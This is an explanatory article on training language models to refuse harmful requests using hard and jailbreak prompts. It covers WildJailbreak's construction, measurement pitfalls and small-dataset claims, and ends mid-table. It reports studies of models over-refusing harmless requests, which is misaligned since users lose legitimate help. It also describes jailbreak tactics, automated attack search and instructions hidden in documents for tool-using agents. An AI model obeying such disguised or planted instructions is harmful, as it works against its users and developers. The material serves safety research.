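# Hard prompts for safety training of language models, and whether small selected datasets can match large ones

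## Hard prompts, safety fine-tuning and what counts as a match

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a vast body of text. It can then explain how to write a convincing phishing email as readily as how to bake bread. Safety fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of training meant to stop the model from answering harmful requests without changing the rest of its behaviour. Developers show the model prompts paired with safe responses, or reward it for safe responses it produces itself.

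Safety fine-tuning gives uneven results. A model may refuse a plain harmful prompt, which states the request openly, but answer the same request when the user wraps it in a role play or a hypothetical. A request disguised this way is called a jailbreak prompt. Prompts also vary in how often they draw a harmful answer, from once in a hundred tries to nearly every time. It seems sensible to focus training on the prompts that still get harmful answers, and several research groups have reported that a few hundred or a few thousand selected examples can match datasets many times larger. Such reports often fail to distinguish between three claims, any one of which can be true when the others are false: that hard prompts make good training material, that careful selection beats picking at random, and that a small dataset is enough.

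### How the training works

Supervised safety fine-tuning uses pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt *x* and a safe target *y*, the response that the model should learn to give. The training procedure measures how improbable the model finds the target, token by token:

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

It then adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss, which makes the target more likely. The formula has no term for harm, so the model has to learn the difference between harmful and harmless requests from the pattern across many pairs, and it can learn the wrong one.

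*ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on reasoning models (models that write out a chain of reasoning before the answer), describes two sources of safe targets. A larger "teacher" model can write the responses, or the model under training can write its own after an added instruction warns it that the prompt is harmful. In both cases, a judge model filters out responses it labels as harmful. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI gave a model the text of the relevant safety policy while it wrote its answer, then removed the policy from the finished training example. The trained model learns to reason about the policy without being given its text.

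The wording of the target responses also affects the trained model. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares targets that state a refusal with targets that only explain why the request is a problem. Models trained only on explanations refused fewer harmless requests, and this held as the safety set grew from 256 to 2,048 examples. Two datasets with identical prompts can therefore produce different models, which complicates any claim about which prompts are best.

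Reinforcement learning dispenses with the written target. The model produces its own response, a grader gives it a number, and the training step makes well-graded responses more likely. The grade can be simple. In *ReSI* (2026), a response to a harmful prompt earns 1 if its safety score falls within a set limit and 0 otherwise, and a response to a benign prompt must also comply fully to earn the point. Yuan and colleagues multiply two scores, each between 0 and 1:

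reward = helpfulness × safety

Detailed weapon instructions have a safety score of 0 and receive no reward, however helpful they are. A curt refusal is safe but receives little reward, while a refusal that offers lawful alternatives receives more. The grader may also need training. For Nvidia's model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), developers trained one on pairs of responses in which safe answers were ranked above unsafe ones for harmful prompts, and proper answers above needless refusals for harmless prompts. Supervised training requires a safe answer to every prompt in advance, whereas in reinforcement learning the model must produce one itself at least some of the time.

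### Hardness belongs to a prompt and a model

Language models usually choose each token partly by chance, so the same prompt can draw a refusal now and a harmful answer a minute later. One response sampled in this way is a rollout. If a researcher draws K rollouts for a prompt, its harmful rate is:

harmful rate = (number of rollouts judged harmful) / K

A hard prompt is a harmful request that a particular model often answers harmfully. A prompt is always-failing if the judge labelled every sampled rollout harmful. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) describes its hardness score as "model-conditioned". The study drew 64 rollouts per prompt and took the majority vote of three judges.

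A single rollout gives a poor estimate of the rate. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four open-weight models 876 plain harmful prompts 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (which controls how random the choice of tokens is). The judge labeled each response a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 tries. Prompts that a model answered more often were also less stable, so a single try is least reliable on the prompts that a search for hard examples is meant to find.

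How often a prompt draws a harmful response also depends on the model. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave the same 6,000 prompts, about half of them labelled malicious, to seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. At least one model gave a harmful response to 509 of the prompts. Of those, 159 drew a harmful response from exactly one model, and only 18 drew one from all seven. Each model answered each prompt once, so chance accounts for some of the disagreement.

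Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, largely removed that doubt by sampling 20 responses per prompt. They gave 150 small models the same safety training and then tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on each. They counted any non-refusal as getting past the model, which is a looser standard than requiring a harmful response. When a prompt got past one model at least nine times in ten, it did the same 75.0% of the time to a second model that started from the same pretrained model and saw the same training examples in a different order. The figure was 60.9% when the second model came from a fresh pretraining run on the same data.

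Hardness does carry over between models to some extent. In the same experiment, the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another pretraining run on the same data. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes prompts that tend to work across models, because the models learned from much the same text, from prompts that exploit a quirk of one model and generally fail elsewhere. It puts most automated attacks in the second group. A list of hard prompts contains both kinds, and it goes out of date once someone trains the model on it.

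### What "always" can mean

Suppose that a prompt's true harmful rate is *p* and that the rollouts are independent. The chance that all K of them come out harmful is *p* to the power K. The lowest true rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean sweep only 5% of the time:

pᴷ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/K)

If all 64 rollouts are harmful, the lower bound on the prompt's true failure rate is 95.4%. The bound falls to 86% for 20 out of 20 and 47% for 4 out of 4, so a prompt that fails on all four tries may actually fail less than half the time.

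The textbook error bar does not show this difference. Its formula is the square root of p(1 − p)/K, with the observed rate put in for *p*. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this is zero whenever every outcome is the same, so 4 out of 4 and 64 out of 64 would both appear perfectly certain. The calculation above uses the exact method, which errs on the cautious side. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval or the Wilson approximation. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely puts the lower limit at 55% for four rollouts and leaves it at about 95% for 64.

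Small samples are less reliable when they are used to screen a large pool. The confidence figure applies to one prompt chosen in advance, but a researcher who tests thousands of prompts and keeps those that fail every time will also keep some that did so by chance. A prompt with a true failure rate of 50% has a one in sixteen chance of failing all four rollouts, so if a pool holds 800 such prompts, about 50 of them will appear to always fail. The problem nearly disappears with 64 rollouts, because even a prompt with a true failure rate of 80% has less than a one in a million chance of failing them all.

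More rollouts do not, however, correct a judge that repeats the same mistake. Chang and colleagues found that their main judge often missed refusals on jailbreak prompts. The average non-refusal rate fell from 52.8% to 27.8% after an audit of its labels. Prompts can also be mislabeled. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Any sensible model will answer that request every time. If the judge counts those answers as harmful because of the prompt's label, the prompt will score as extremely hard, and a method that selects hard prompts will include it.

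### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Researchers test safety training by giving the model a separate set of harmful prompts. The attack success rate is the share of those prompts that get a harmful response, so lower is safer. If the model responds once to each prompt, this rate estimates the probability of a harmful response, averaged over the test set.

Some researchers sample several responses to each prompt and count an attack as successful if any of them works. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per try, which becomes about 60% over 90 tries even though the model is no less safe on any single try. The effect is just as large in practice. For the 160 prompts mentioned above, an earlier study had reported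 a 31% success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat with one response per prompt and no jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt at a high temperature, also without a jailbreak, and got 83%. Their judge differed from the original, but most of the gap must come from counting a success in any of 50 responses instead of in one. Attack success rates from two papers are comparable only if both allowed the same number of tries.

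Fair comparisons also require judging responses in similar ways. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. The attacks' success rate was 96.0% when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a stronger model judged whether the response gave specific and convincing help. On one model, many of the responses first counted as successes only translated the request back into English.

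Using one judge throughout is not a full remedy. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation between what a judge reports and the true rate α:

reported rate = (share of harmful responses caught) × α + (share of safe responses wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

Suppose two models both give harmful responses to half the prompts. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones, it reports a failure rate of 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, it reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time for both models, but the second looks 14 points safer. This could easily happen in a comparison of safety datasets, because models trained on different safe responses refuse in different styles.

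Even a perfectly measured attack success rate is not enough to evaluate a model, because one that refuses every request scores zero, as Gupta and colleagues note, and is useless. The companion measure is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an everyday programming question with an alarming verb. Jailbreak-shaped benign prompts, which are harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, also test for over-refusal and are directly relevant to training with jailbreaks.

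One measure cannot stand in for the other. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both across 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). Some of their results on one benchmark, OR-Bench, show how widely models differ:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
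| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refuses two in five harmless prompts and still fails on more than a tenth of the toxic ones. Qwen does well on both, so a model can in principle refuse toxic prompts and answer harmless ones, but further safety training can improve one at the expense of the other. Anthropic reported that, on a set of cybersecurity coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but also refused harmless ones more often. A small dataset that matches a large one on attack success alone may therefore have just taught the model to refuse more requests of every kind.

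### Three comparisons behind one phrase

When a paper reports that a small safety dataset matches a large one, the result depends on what the small set was up against.

One way to evaluate a small selected dataset is to compare it with the full pool it came from. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), training on 700 examples from a pool of 40,000 lowered attack success about as much as training on the whole pool. This result shows that most of the pool was unnecessary for that model and those tests, which supports the claim that a small dataset can be enough. It does not show that the selection method helped, since any 700 examples from the pool might have done as well.

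A tie with the full pool is also easy to get when both models score near zero. If each model gives no harmful response to 100 test prompts, either could still have a true harmful-response rate of just under 3%, so one could be several times less safe than the other. Detecting such a difference requires harder tests or many more prompts.

Showing that selection helps requires a random control, meaning a randomly drawn subset of the same size, with the same kind of safe targets and the same training. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) includes one. With 150 safety examples, the harmful response rate was 20.39% with its selection method and 27.39% with random sampling. With 500 examples, the rates were 7.79% and 8.70%, a gap no larger than the reported margins of error. Selection clearly helped at the smaller size, but increasing the number of random examples from 150 to 500 lowered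 the rate far more than selection did at either size.

A random control has limits. One random draw may be lucky or unlucky, so careful experimenters repeat the draw. Gupta and colleagues took their random subset from prompts that had already produced both harmful and safe rollouts on the target model, so the control had already been through half of the selection process. That is a fair test of ranking prompts by hardness, but it probably understates the benefit of the whole procedure over picking prompts at random without any filtering. Beating a random control also does not show that the small set is enough, because both subsets may perform much worse than the full pool.

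The remaining comparison sets the small dataset against a different and larger one, often from another research group. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) does this with 2,400 examples. This comparison may be the most useful one for a team deciding what to train on, because the team could actually use either dataset, but it is the weakest evidence about size or selection. The datasets can also differ in their prompts, in who or what wrote the safe targets, and in how many harmless requests they include, and any of these could explain the outcome. The paper's own tests show that the mixture of examples can change the result. Its dataset combines harmful prompts with examples meant to prevent over-refusal, and when the researchers trained on the same number of examples but used only the harmful kind, the model over-refused severely.

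Testing whether hard prompts in particular help requires an even narrower design. It would compare equal numbers of hard and easier prompts from one pool, with safe targets from the same source, and report both measures at the end.

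## Jailbreak prompts mined from real chat logs in WildTeaming

Several of the experiments with small safety datasets take their prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection. Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities built it for *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024). At the time, leading developers kept their safety training data private, even when they released a model's weights, and the public datasets contained few jailbreak prompts.

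WildJailbreak is still in use. *ReSI*, published in October 2026, takes its safety prompts from WildJailbreak's training set. Gupta and colleagues ranked prompts from WildJailbreak by harmful rate. The 700 examples in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* are a subset of it, and *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* compares its own 2,400 examples with WildJailbreak. Any quirk in how WildJailbreak was made can therefore affect these later results.

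### A filter for prompts that work

The team wanted jailbreaks that ordinary users had written without being asked to attack a model. They took single-turn conversations (one prompt and one response) from two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, keeping those in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged either the prompt or the response as harmful. They included conversations where only the response was flagged because the tool sometimes missed well-disguised requests.

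Some flagged prompts state the harmful request openly, which makes them useless for studying disguises. To remove these, WildTeaming sent each flagged prompt to Tulu2-7B, a model with only light safety training, and kept the prompt only if a judge model, Llama Guard, labeled the response harmful. About 16,850 prompts remained, roughly 7,900 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 9,000 from WildChat.

This filter is an early and rough way to select hard prompts. The idea is that even a weak model refuses obvious requests, so a prompt that gets past it probably contains a disguise. Some undisguised prompts must have passed the filter, because a model trained on the same data as Tulu2-7B gave harmful responses to 20.8% of the plain requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. The filter also measures hardness against only one weak model. On a jailbreak test the team built later, Tulu2-7B gave harmful responses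 to 63.6% of the prompts and Llama-3-8B to 14.8%.

### From prompts to tactics and back

WildTeaming used the 16,850 prompts as a source of tactics rather than as training examples. Tactics are ways of disguising a request, such as a fictional setting, an added disclaimer or a humorous tone. Researchers read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 tactics. For each prompt in the full set, GPT-4 then restated the underlying request in plain words, identified the tactics used and defined any that were not yet defined.

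This produced 105,438 instances, or about six per prompt. Many were the same tactic under different names, so the team grouped them into 5,688 clusters by the similarity of their definitions.

WildTeaming mines jailbreak tactics from real chat logs and recombines them to make new jailbreak prompts. A language model receives a plain harmful request and a few randomly chosen tactics, and rewrites the request using them. Two classifiers then remove rewrites that strayed from the original topic or lost their harmful intent.

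### The four parts of WildJailbreak

The dataset has about 262,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Half the design concerns harm and the other half concerns disguise:

| Part | Pairs | Source of the prompts | Target response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4, across 13 categories of risk | Refusal written by GPT-3.5 |
| Plain benign | 50,050 | GPT-4, using alarming words or sensitive topics harmlessly | Answer written by GPT-3.5 |
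| Jailbreak | 82,728 | Rewrites of the plain harmful prompts | The refusal from the plain version |
| Jailbreak-shaped benign | 78,706 | Rewrites of the plain benign prompts | Answer written by GPT-3.5 |

The team told GPT-3.5 to make its refusals as helpful as possible, for instance by suggesting a lawful alternative. They gave each jailbreak prompt the same refusal as the plain version of the request. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) makes this consistency the training goal. It describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, because the wording changes the response even though the intent stays the same. The researchers paired 100 harmful prompts with jailbreak versions and trained the model to respond to both in the same way.

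The labels that divide WildJailbreak into four parts are imperfect. The classifier that screened prompts for harm agreed with human annotators on 90% of plain prompts but only 81% of disguised ones. Some of the "harmful" labels are also debatable. One of WildTeaming's examples of a plain harmful request asks the model to diagnose the user's symptoms and say whether they have a psychotic disorder. Like the request for dating-app tips that Chouldechova and colleagues found, it could rank as very hard simply because sensible models answer it.

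The prompts are also synthetic and somewhat repetitive. The team acknowledges that they do not fully resemble what real users write and may carry the style of the models that wrote them. The phrase "you are a" occurs 15,371 times in the 82,728 jailbreak prompts, even after the team removed some prompts with common openings. This repetition gives some reason to hope that a well-chosen subset could work as well as the full dataset.

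WildTeaming selected the test prompts in WildJailbreak for hardness. From about 12,000 candidates, it kept those that got past at least one of several weak models, which left 2,000 jailbreak prompts. It also added 250 benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks, to measure over-refusal. The training set was not selected for hardness, since its prompts did not have to get past any particular model.

### Why refusing plain requests is not enough

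In *Jailbroken* (2023), a year before WildJailbreak appeared, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work. One is competing objectives: developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a jailbreak can make refusing mean breaking a harmless-looking instruction.

The other explanation is mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses far more text, and more varied text, than safety training, so a model picks up abilities that safety training doesn't cover. For example, it may be able to read and follow a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse harmful requests written that way.

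To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues built attacks on each principle and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Their main test used 32 harmful prompts taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, the kind of requests the companies had specifically worked on. The new attacks succeeded on all 32 and on over 96% of the prompts overall, including a larger set that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had both refused in plain form. The researchers counted any on-topic response as a success, accurate or not, so these figures may overstate how often the attacks produced real help.

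Wei and colleagues could not see the companies' training data, so their account of the gap in safety training was an informed guess. The WildJailbreak experiments come closer to a direct test because the researchers controlled the training data. They trained the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no safety training, on 300,000 general instruction examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak. Before training, they removed refusals from the general examples because some of those responses began by refusing and then complied.

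The table gives the results as percentages. The plain requests come from HarmBench, and the outside jailbreaks combine HarmBench requests with templates from Do Anything Now, an earlier collection of human-written jailbreaks. The last column shows over-refusal.

| WildJailbreak data added | Plain requests answered harmfully | Outside jailbreaks answered harmfully | WildJailbreak test prompts answered harmfully | Jailbreak-shaped benign prompts refused |
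|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| All four parts | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Plain only | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreak-style only | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Harmful only | 5.7 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| Harmful jailbreaks only | 32.1 | 44.3 | 1.0 | 54.8 |

The model trained on plain prompts refused nearly all plain harmful requests but still answered more than half of the disguised ones. In separate runs with matched sizes, adding more plain data reduced attack success much less than switching to jailbreak-style prompts. Attack success on the WildJailbreak test was 64.0% after training on 2,000 plain examples and 57.0% after training on 60,000. It was 10.8% after training on 2,000 jailbreak-style examples, about half of them harmless.

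That fits mismatched generalization well but does not rule out competing objectives. Many of the mined tactics work by giving the model a role or a set of rules, and training on such prompts could teach it both to recognize the disguise and to put safety ahead of the instructions. Learning to refuse plain requests also helps a little against jailbreaks. In the matched runs, training on 60,000 plain examples reduced the success rate of outside jailbreaks from 74.7% to 46.3%.

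More surprisingly, the model trained only on jailbreak-style examples refused almost every disguised request in the WildJailbreak test but answered a fifth of the plain ones. With 60,000 examples, it still failed on 15.7% of plain requests, compared with 0.6% for a model trained on the same number of plain examples. The prompts that defeat a safety-trained model are mostly disguised, so a training set selected only for hardness may not teach a model to refuse plain requests. This risk is probably smaller for a model that, unlike the base version of Llama 2, already refuses plain requests before the extra training.

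The models trained only on harmful data had the lowest attack success rates but were the least usable in the table, because they refused more than half of the harmless prompts written in a jailbreak style. The model trained only on harmful jailbreaks had learned to refuse prompts because of that style, rather than becoming more cautious in general. It refused just 7.2% of ordinary harmless prompts with alarming words, slightly fewer than the model trained without safety data. Adding the benign parts reduced refusals of harmless jailbreak-style prompts from 54.4% to 1.6%, but raised attack success from 0.2% to 1.7%.

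Scores on the WildJailbreak test are low partly because the same method disguised the harmful requests in both the test and the training set, though the requests themselves differ. The outside jailbreaks are a better guide to new attacks, and 14.0% of them still succeeded after training on the full dataset. Training on a related dataset can cause the same problem. WildGuardMix, for example, shares WildChat as a source with WildJailbreak. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that a harm detector trained on WildGuardMix scored modestly lower on WildJailbreak when the test included only the 412 prompts that least resembled the training data.

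### More data kept helping

The team then varied the amount of WildJailbreak data, training a new model each time on 150,000 general examples plus between 2,000 and 60,000 WildJailbreak examples drawn evenly from the four parts. The table below has the same columns as the previous one.

| WildJailbreak examples | Plain requests | Outside jailbreaks | WildJailbreak test | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
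| 0 | 69.2 | 74.7 | 72.5 | 0.4 |
| 2,000 | 6.9 | 33.7 | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| 4,000 | 7.5 | 33.0 | 11.1 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 20,000 | 4.4 | 23.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 40,000 | 4.4 | 12.3 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 60,000 | 2.5 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The first 2,000 examples made by far the biggest difference. They cut attack success on the WildJailbreak test by 63 points, though only about 500 of them were jailbreak prompts with refusals. Taken alone, this result suggests that a small set is enough.

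Adding the other 58,000 examples cut the remaining failures on the WildJailbreak test by three-quarters. It also cut the success rate of outside jailbreaks from about one in three to one in seven, which is a large difference for a model with millions of users. Over-refusal fell too, from 8.8% to 3.2%, so the model did not become safer simply by refusing more requests.

The gains on jailbreak prompts are well beyond what chance in the choice of test prompts would produce. Failures fell from about 190 to 46 on the 2,000 WildJailbreak test prompts, and from 101 to 43 on the 300 outside jailbreaks. The evidence for plain requests is much weaker. HarmBench supplied only 159 of them, so the fall from 6.9% to 2.5% means 4 failures instead of 11. Researchers who tested only plain requests could easily have reported that 2,000 training examples matched 60,000.

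In a further series, the team combined all 300,000 general examples with up to 200,000 from WildJailbreak. Attack success on the WildJailbreak test kept falling, from 4.3% with 20,000 WildJailbreak examples to 1.7% with 200,000. Jailbreaks from other sources still succeeded 14.0% of the time with 200,000 examples, about the same as with 60,000 in the smaller mixture. Extra data therefore seems to have stopped helping much against jailbreaks from other sources at around 40,000 to 60,000 examples, but it kept helping against attacks made by the same method as the training data.

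The larger safety sets did little harm to the model's general abilities. The model trained with 200,000 safety examples scored higher than the one trained with none on MT-Bench, a test of conversation (6.29 against 5.84 out of 10), and slightly lower on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares responses with those of another model (a win rate of 74.6% against 75.9%). A developer who already had the data would have little reason to use less of it. The researchers concluded that 2,000 examples improve safety significantly but that robust safety takes substantially more.

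These results count against the claim that a small dataset is enough. They are weaker evidence about careful selection, because the team drew every subset at random within the four parts. A well-chosen set of 2,000 examples might have done better, but the study didn't test this. Later work would need to show that a small selected set can close the gap between 2,000 and 60,000 random examples on disguised requests without increasing over-refusal.

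The scaling curve also calls for caution. The 4,000-example model did slightly worse than the 2,000-example model on the WildJailbreak test, which suggests that differences of a point or two between neighboring rows are training noise. Each model made two passes over its mixture, so the one with 60,000 safety examples took about 30 times as many training steps on safety as the one with 2,000, and some of the improvement may come from this extra training. Training on the same 2,000 examples 30 times over would help separate the effect of more training from that of more varied examples, though it could also cause the model to memorize them.

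Later evidence suggests that much of the pool is of little use for training a given model. For *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team sampled eight responses from Qwen3-4B to each harmful prompt, plain or disguised, in the WildJailbreak training set. They dropped every prompt whose eight responses were all safe or all unsafe, because their reinforcement learning method compares better and worse responses to the same prompt. This left 13,700 prompts with the model's reasoning turned on and 6,700 with it off, or about 10% and 5% of the pool if the team started from all 132,778 harmful prompts. The report does not give separate counts for the dropped prompts that drew only safe responses and those that drew only unsafe ones.

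### Paid attackers, chat logs and automated search

Before WildTeaming, developers got hard prompts mostly by hiring people to attack a model, a practice known as red-teaming. Hired attackers can follow instructions about which risks to explore and adapt when an attack fails, but they are expensive, which limits how many prompts they can write and how many tactics they try.

WildTeaming counted the tactics in prompts from each source. A sample of 500 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset built largely by paid workers, averaged 1.8 tactics per prompt, compared with 6.3 in the chat logs. The comparison favors the logs somewhat, because those prompts had already passed a filter for beating a model. Longer prompts with more tactics are also not necessarily better attacks. Still, the difference is big enough to suggest that most prompts from paid workers were fairly direct.

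Training on HH-RLHF reduced attack success on plain requests from 59.1% to 45.3%, but it did not reduce the success of outside jailbreaks (66.0% before and 68.0% after), and it raised over-refusal of ordinary harmless prompts from 8.4% to 14.0%. Training on a mixture of three public safety datasets gave an attack success rate of 66.0% on plain requests, worse than the 59.1% with no safety data. The cause may be the responses in these datasets rather than the prompts. Two of the three contain pairs of responses in which one is only better relative to the other, and the researchers suspect that the "better" response was often a poor example to train on.

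Automated methods remove the cost of labor but have other problems. Some use the model's gradients to search for a string of characters that makes a harmful response more likely. These methods require access to the weights and tend to produce gibberish that no real user would write. WildTeaming estimates that GCG, the best-known of these methods, would need about 15 hours on a high-end chip to produce 30 candidate prompts for a single request.

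Other methods, of which PAIR is the standard example, use one language model to rewrite a request repeatedly based on the target model's responses. PAIR was about as good as WildTeaming at finding a single successful attack, with success rates of 94.3% against 93.1% on Vicuna-7B and 78.6% against 79.9% on GPT-4. WildTeaming was better at finding several distinct attacks for the same request. Averaged over goals of one to five distinct attacks within 30 tries, its success rate was 88.1% on Vicuna-7B and 60.1% on GPT-4, compared with 59.5% and 44.9% for PAIR.

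One working attack may be enough to test a model, but variety matters more in training, since a model that sees the same trick a thousand times mainly learns to refuse that trick. PAIR's prompts are less varied, but they are aimed at a particular target, so they are hard for the model that will train on them. WildTeaming writes training prompts without using the target model, which takes little compute but also means that many of the prompts will be easy.

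A newer approach trains the attacker and the target together. In *GPT-Red* (2026), a grader scores how close the target's response comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker learns to raise the score and the target learns to lower it. The researchers reject attacks that do not look like a plausible user conversation. They also reject attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation, because the attacker would otherwise earn a high score for a response that gives the user nothing new. The prompts change along with the model, so they do not go out of date the way a fixed list does.

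### What developers of open models report

Most developers say little about their use of these methods, so its extent is hard to judge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review of public documentation, names three models whose developers describe their safety data filtering in at least a paragraph: gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano and Phi-4. Some of the text in these descriptions is about safety fine-tuning, not what the developers removed from the pretraining data.

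Nvidia's reports on its Nemotron 3 models are among the more detailed, and they show a shift toward hard prompts. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, released in December 2025, Nvidia collected unsafe prompts from four public datasets, two covering harmful content and two covering common jailbreaks, and balanced them with safe prompts. It varied the style of refusal by topic, so that a prompt about self-harm would lead to a helpline, and used a classifier to filter the target responses for quality. The report does not mention selecting safety prompts by difficulty.

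*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) kept the same four sources and added synthetic prompts meant to provoke over-refusal, along with others about demographic bias and copyright. Its developers also sorted prompts by the kind of response each should get, such as a short refusal, supportive resources or an answer to only the harmless part of the request. To find hard prompts for reinforcement learning, they used a method based on PAIR to rewrite prompts from the fine-tuning data into attacks on an early version of the model, and collected the rewrites with high attack success rates. A separate set of training tasks aimed to reduce over-refusal.

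With *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia applied the same principle to models that use tools. The threat is an instruction hidden in a document, such as a support ticket or a résumé, that the model reads during a harmless task. An attacking model rewrote the instruction until the defending model obeyed it, and Nvidia kept only the successful attacks. These accounts describe how the prompts were made but don't compare them with the same number of unselected prompts, so they show only that a major developer thinks hard prompts are worth the trouble of finding.

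The Qwen team's experiment with a few thousand filtered WildJailbreak prompts shows that changing the reward can change the results greatly even when the prompts stay the same. When the reward counted only safety, Qwen3-4B with its reasoning turned off became 100% safe according to one judge, but it refused 96.6% of the time, which made it almost useless. A second reward also scored helpfulness and penalized refusals. Training with that reward lowered the refusal rate from 12.9% to 5.3% and raised safety from 64.7% to 98.1%, though a different judge put the trained model's safety at 86.5%.

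## Prompts ranked by how often the model fails in Self-Mined Hardness

The Qwen team kept WildJailbreak prompts that drew both safe and unsafe responses, but it treated a prompt that drew one unsafe response in eight tries the same as one that drew seven. In *Self-Mined Hardness* (May 2026), Gupta and colleagues instead ranked prompts by harmful rate and trained on the highest-ranked ones. The hardness is "self-mined" because the model being trained generates both the unsafe responses used to rank the prompts and the safe responses it then learns from.

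### From 5,000 prompts to a ranked list

The experiment used two of Meta's models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with about 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. Meta had already safety-trained both. The researchers drew 5,000 prompts at random from the harmful jailbreak prompts in WildJailbreak. Each model then answered every prompt 64 times at a temperature of 1, producing 320,000 responses per model.

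Three judge models (WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3) labeled each response, and it counted as harmful if at least two of them agreed. The results divided the prompts into three groups:

| Result over 64 rollouts | 8B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Never harmful | 2,607 | 2,504 |
| Harmful every time | 5 | 8 |
| Sometimes harmful | 2,388 | 2,488 |

Just over half of these jailbreaks never worked on either model, but a prompt with no harmful response in 64 tries could still have a true harmful rate of up to 4.6%. The researchers dropped prompts on which the model never failed, because they gave it nothing to correct, and prompts on which it always failed, because it had produced no safe response to learn from.

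For each remaining prompt, the researchers picked one of the model's safe rollouts at random as the safe target. They used the same target wherever the prompt appeared, so a difference between two training sets could not come from one having better-written responses.

Ranking prompts this way takes a lot of computing, even though the resulting training set is small. The hardest half of the 8B model's list contains 1,194 prompts, which works out to about 268 rollouts and 800 judge verdicts for every prompt the model trained on.

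### How hard the hardest half is

Most of the usable prompts failed only occasionally:

| Harmful rate | 8B prompts | 3B prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 115 | 116 |
| 60–80% | 124 | 174 |
| 40–60% | 197 | 267 |
| 20–40% | 370 | 406 |
| 10–20% | 339 | 360 |
| 5–10% | 502 | 465 |
| Under 5% | 741 | 700 |

The cutoff for the "hardest half" was only 6 harmful rollouts out of 64 (9.4%) on the 8B model and 8 out of 64 (12.5%) on the 3B model. Nearly two thirds of the prompts in the 8B model's hardest half had a harmful rate below 40%, so the model usually answered a typical "hard" prompt safely.

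Taking the midpoint of each band gives an average harmful rate of roughly 38% in the 8B model's hardest half and 21% in a random half of the same list. The two sets share about half their prompts, because a random half draws equally from the top and bottom of the list. The experiment therefore compares a moderately hard set with a somewhat easier one, and comparing the top tenth with a random tenth could give a different result.

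Gupta and colleagues chose the halfway cutoff after looking at these distributions, which they list as a caveat. They reasoned that the lower half adds little, because the 8B model failed exactly once in 64 tries on 39% of those prompts. The training code saved a copy of the model every 50 prompts, so they could easily have reported results at other cutoffs to show whether the findings depend on stopping at half.

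### The five training conditions

The researchers trained each model under five conditions, all using LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains small added matrices.

| Condition | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts |
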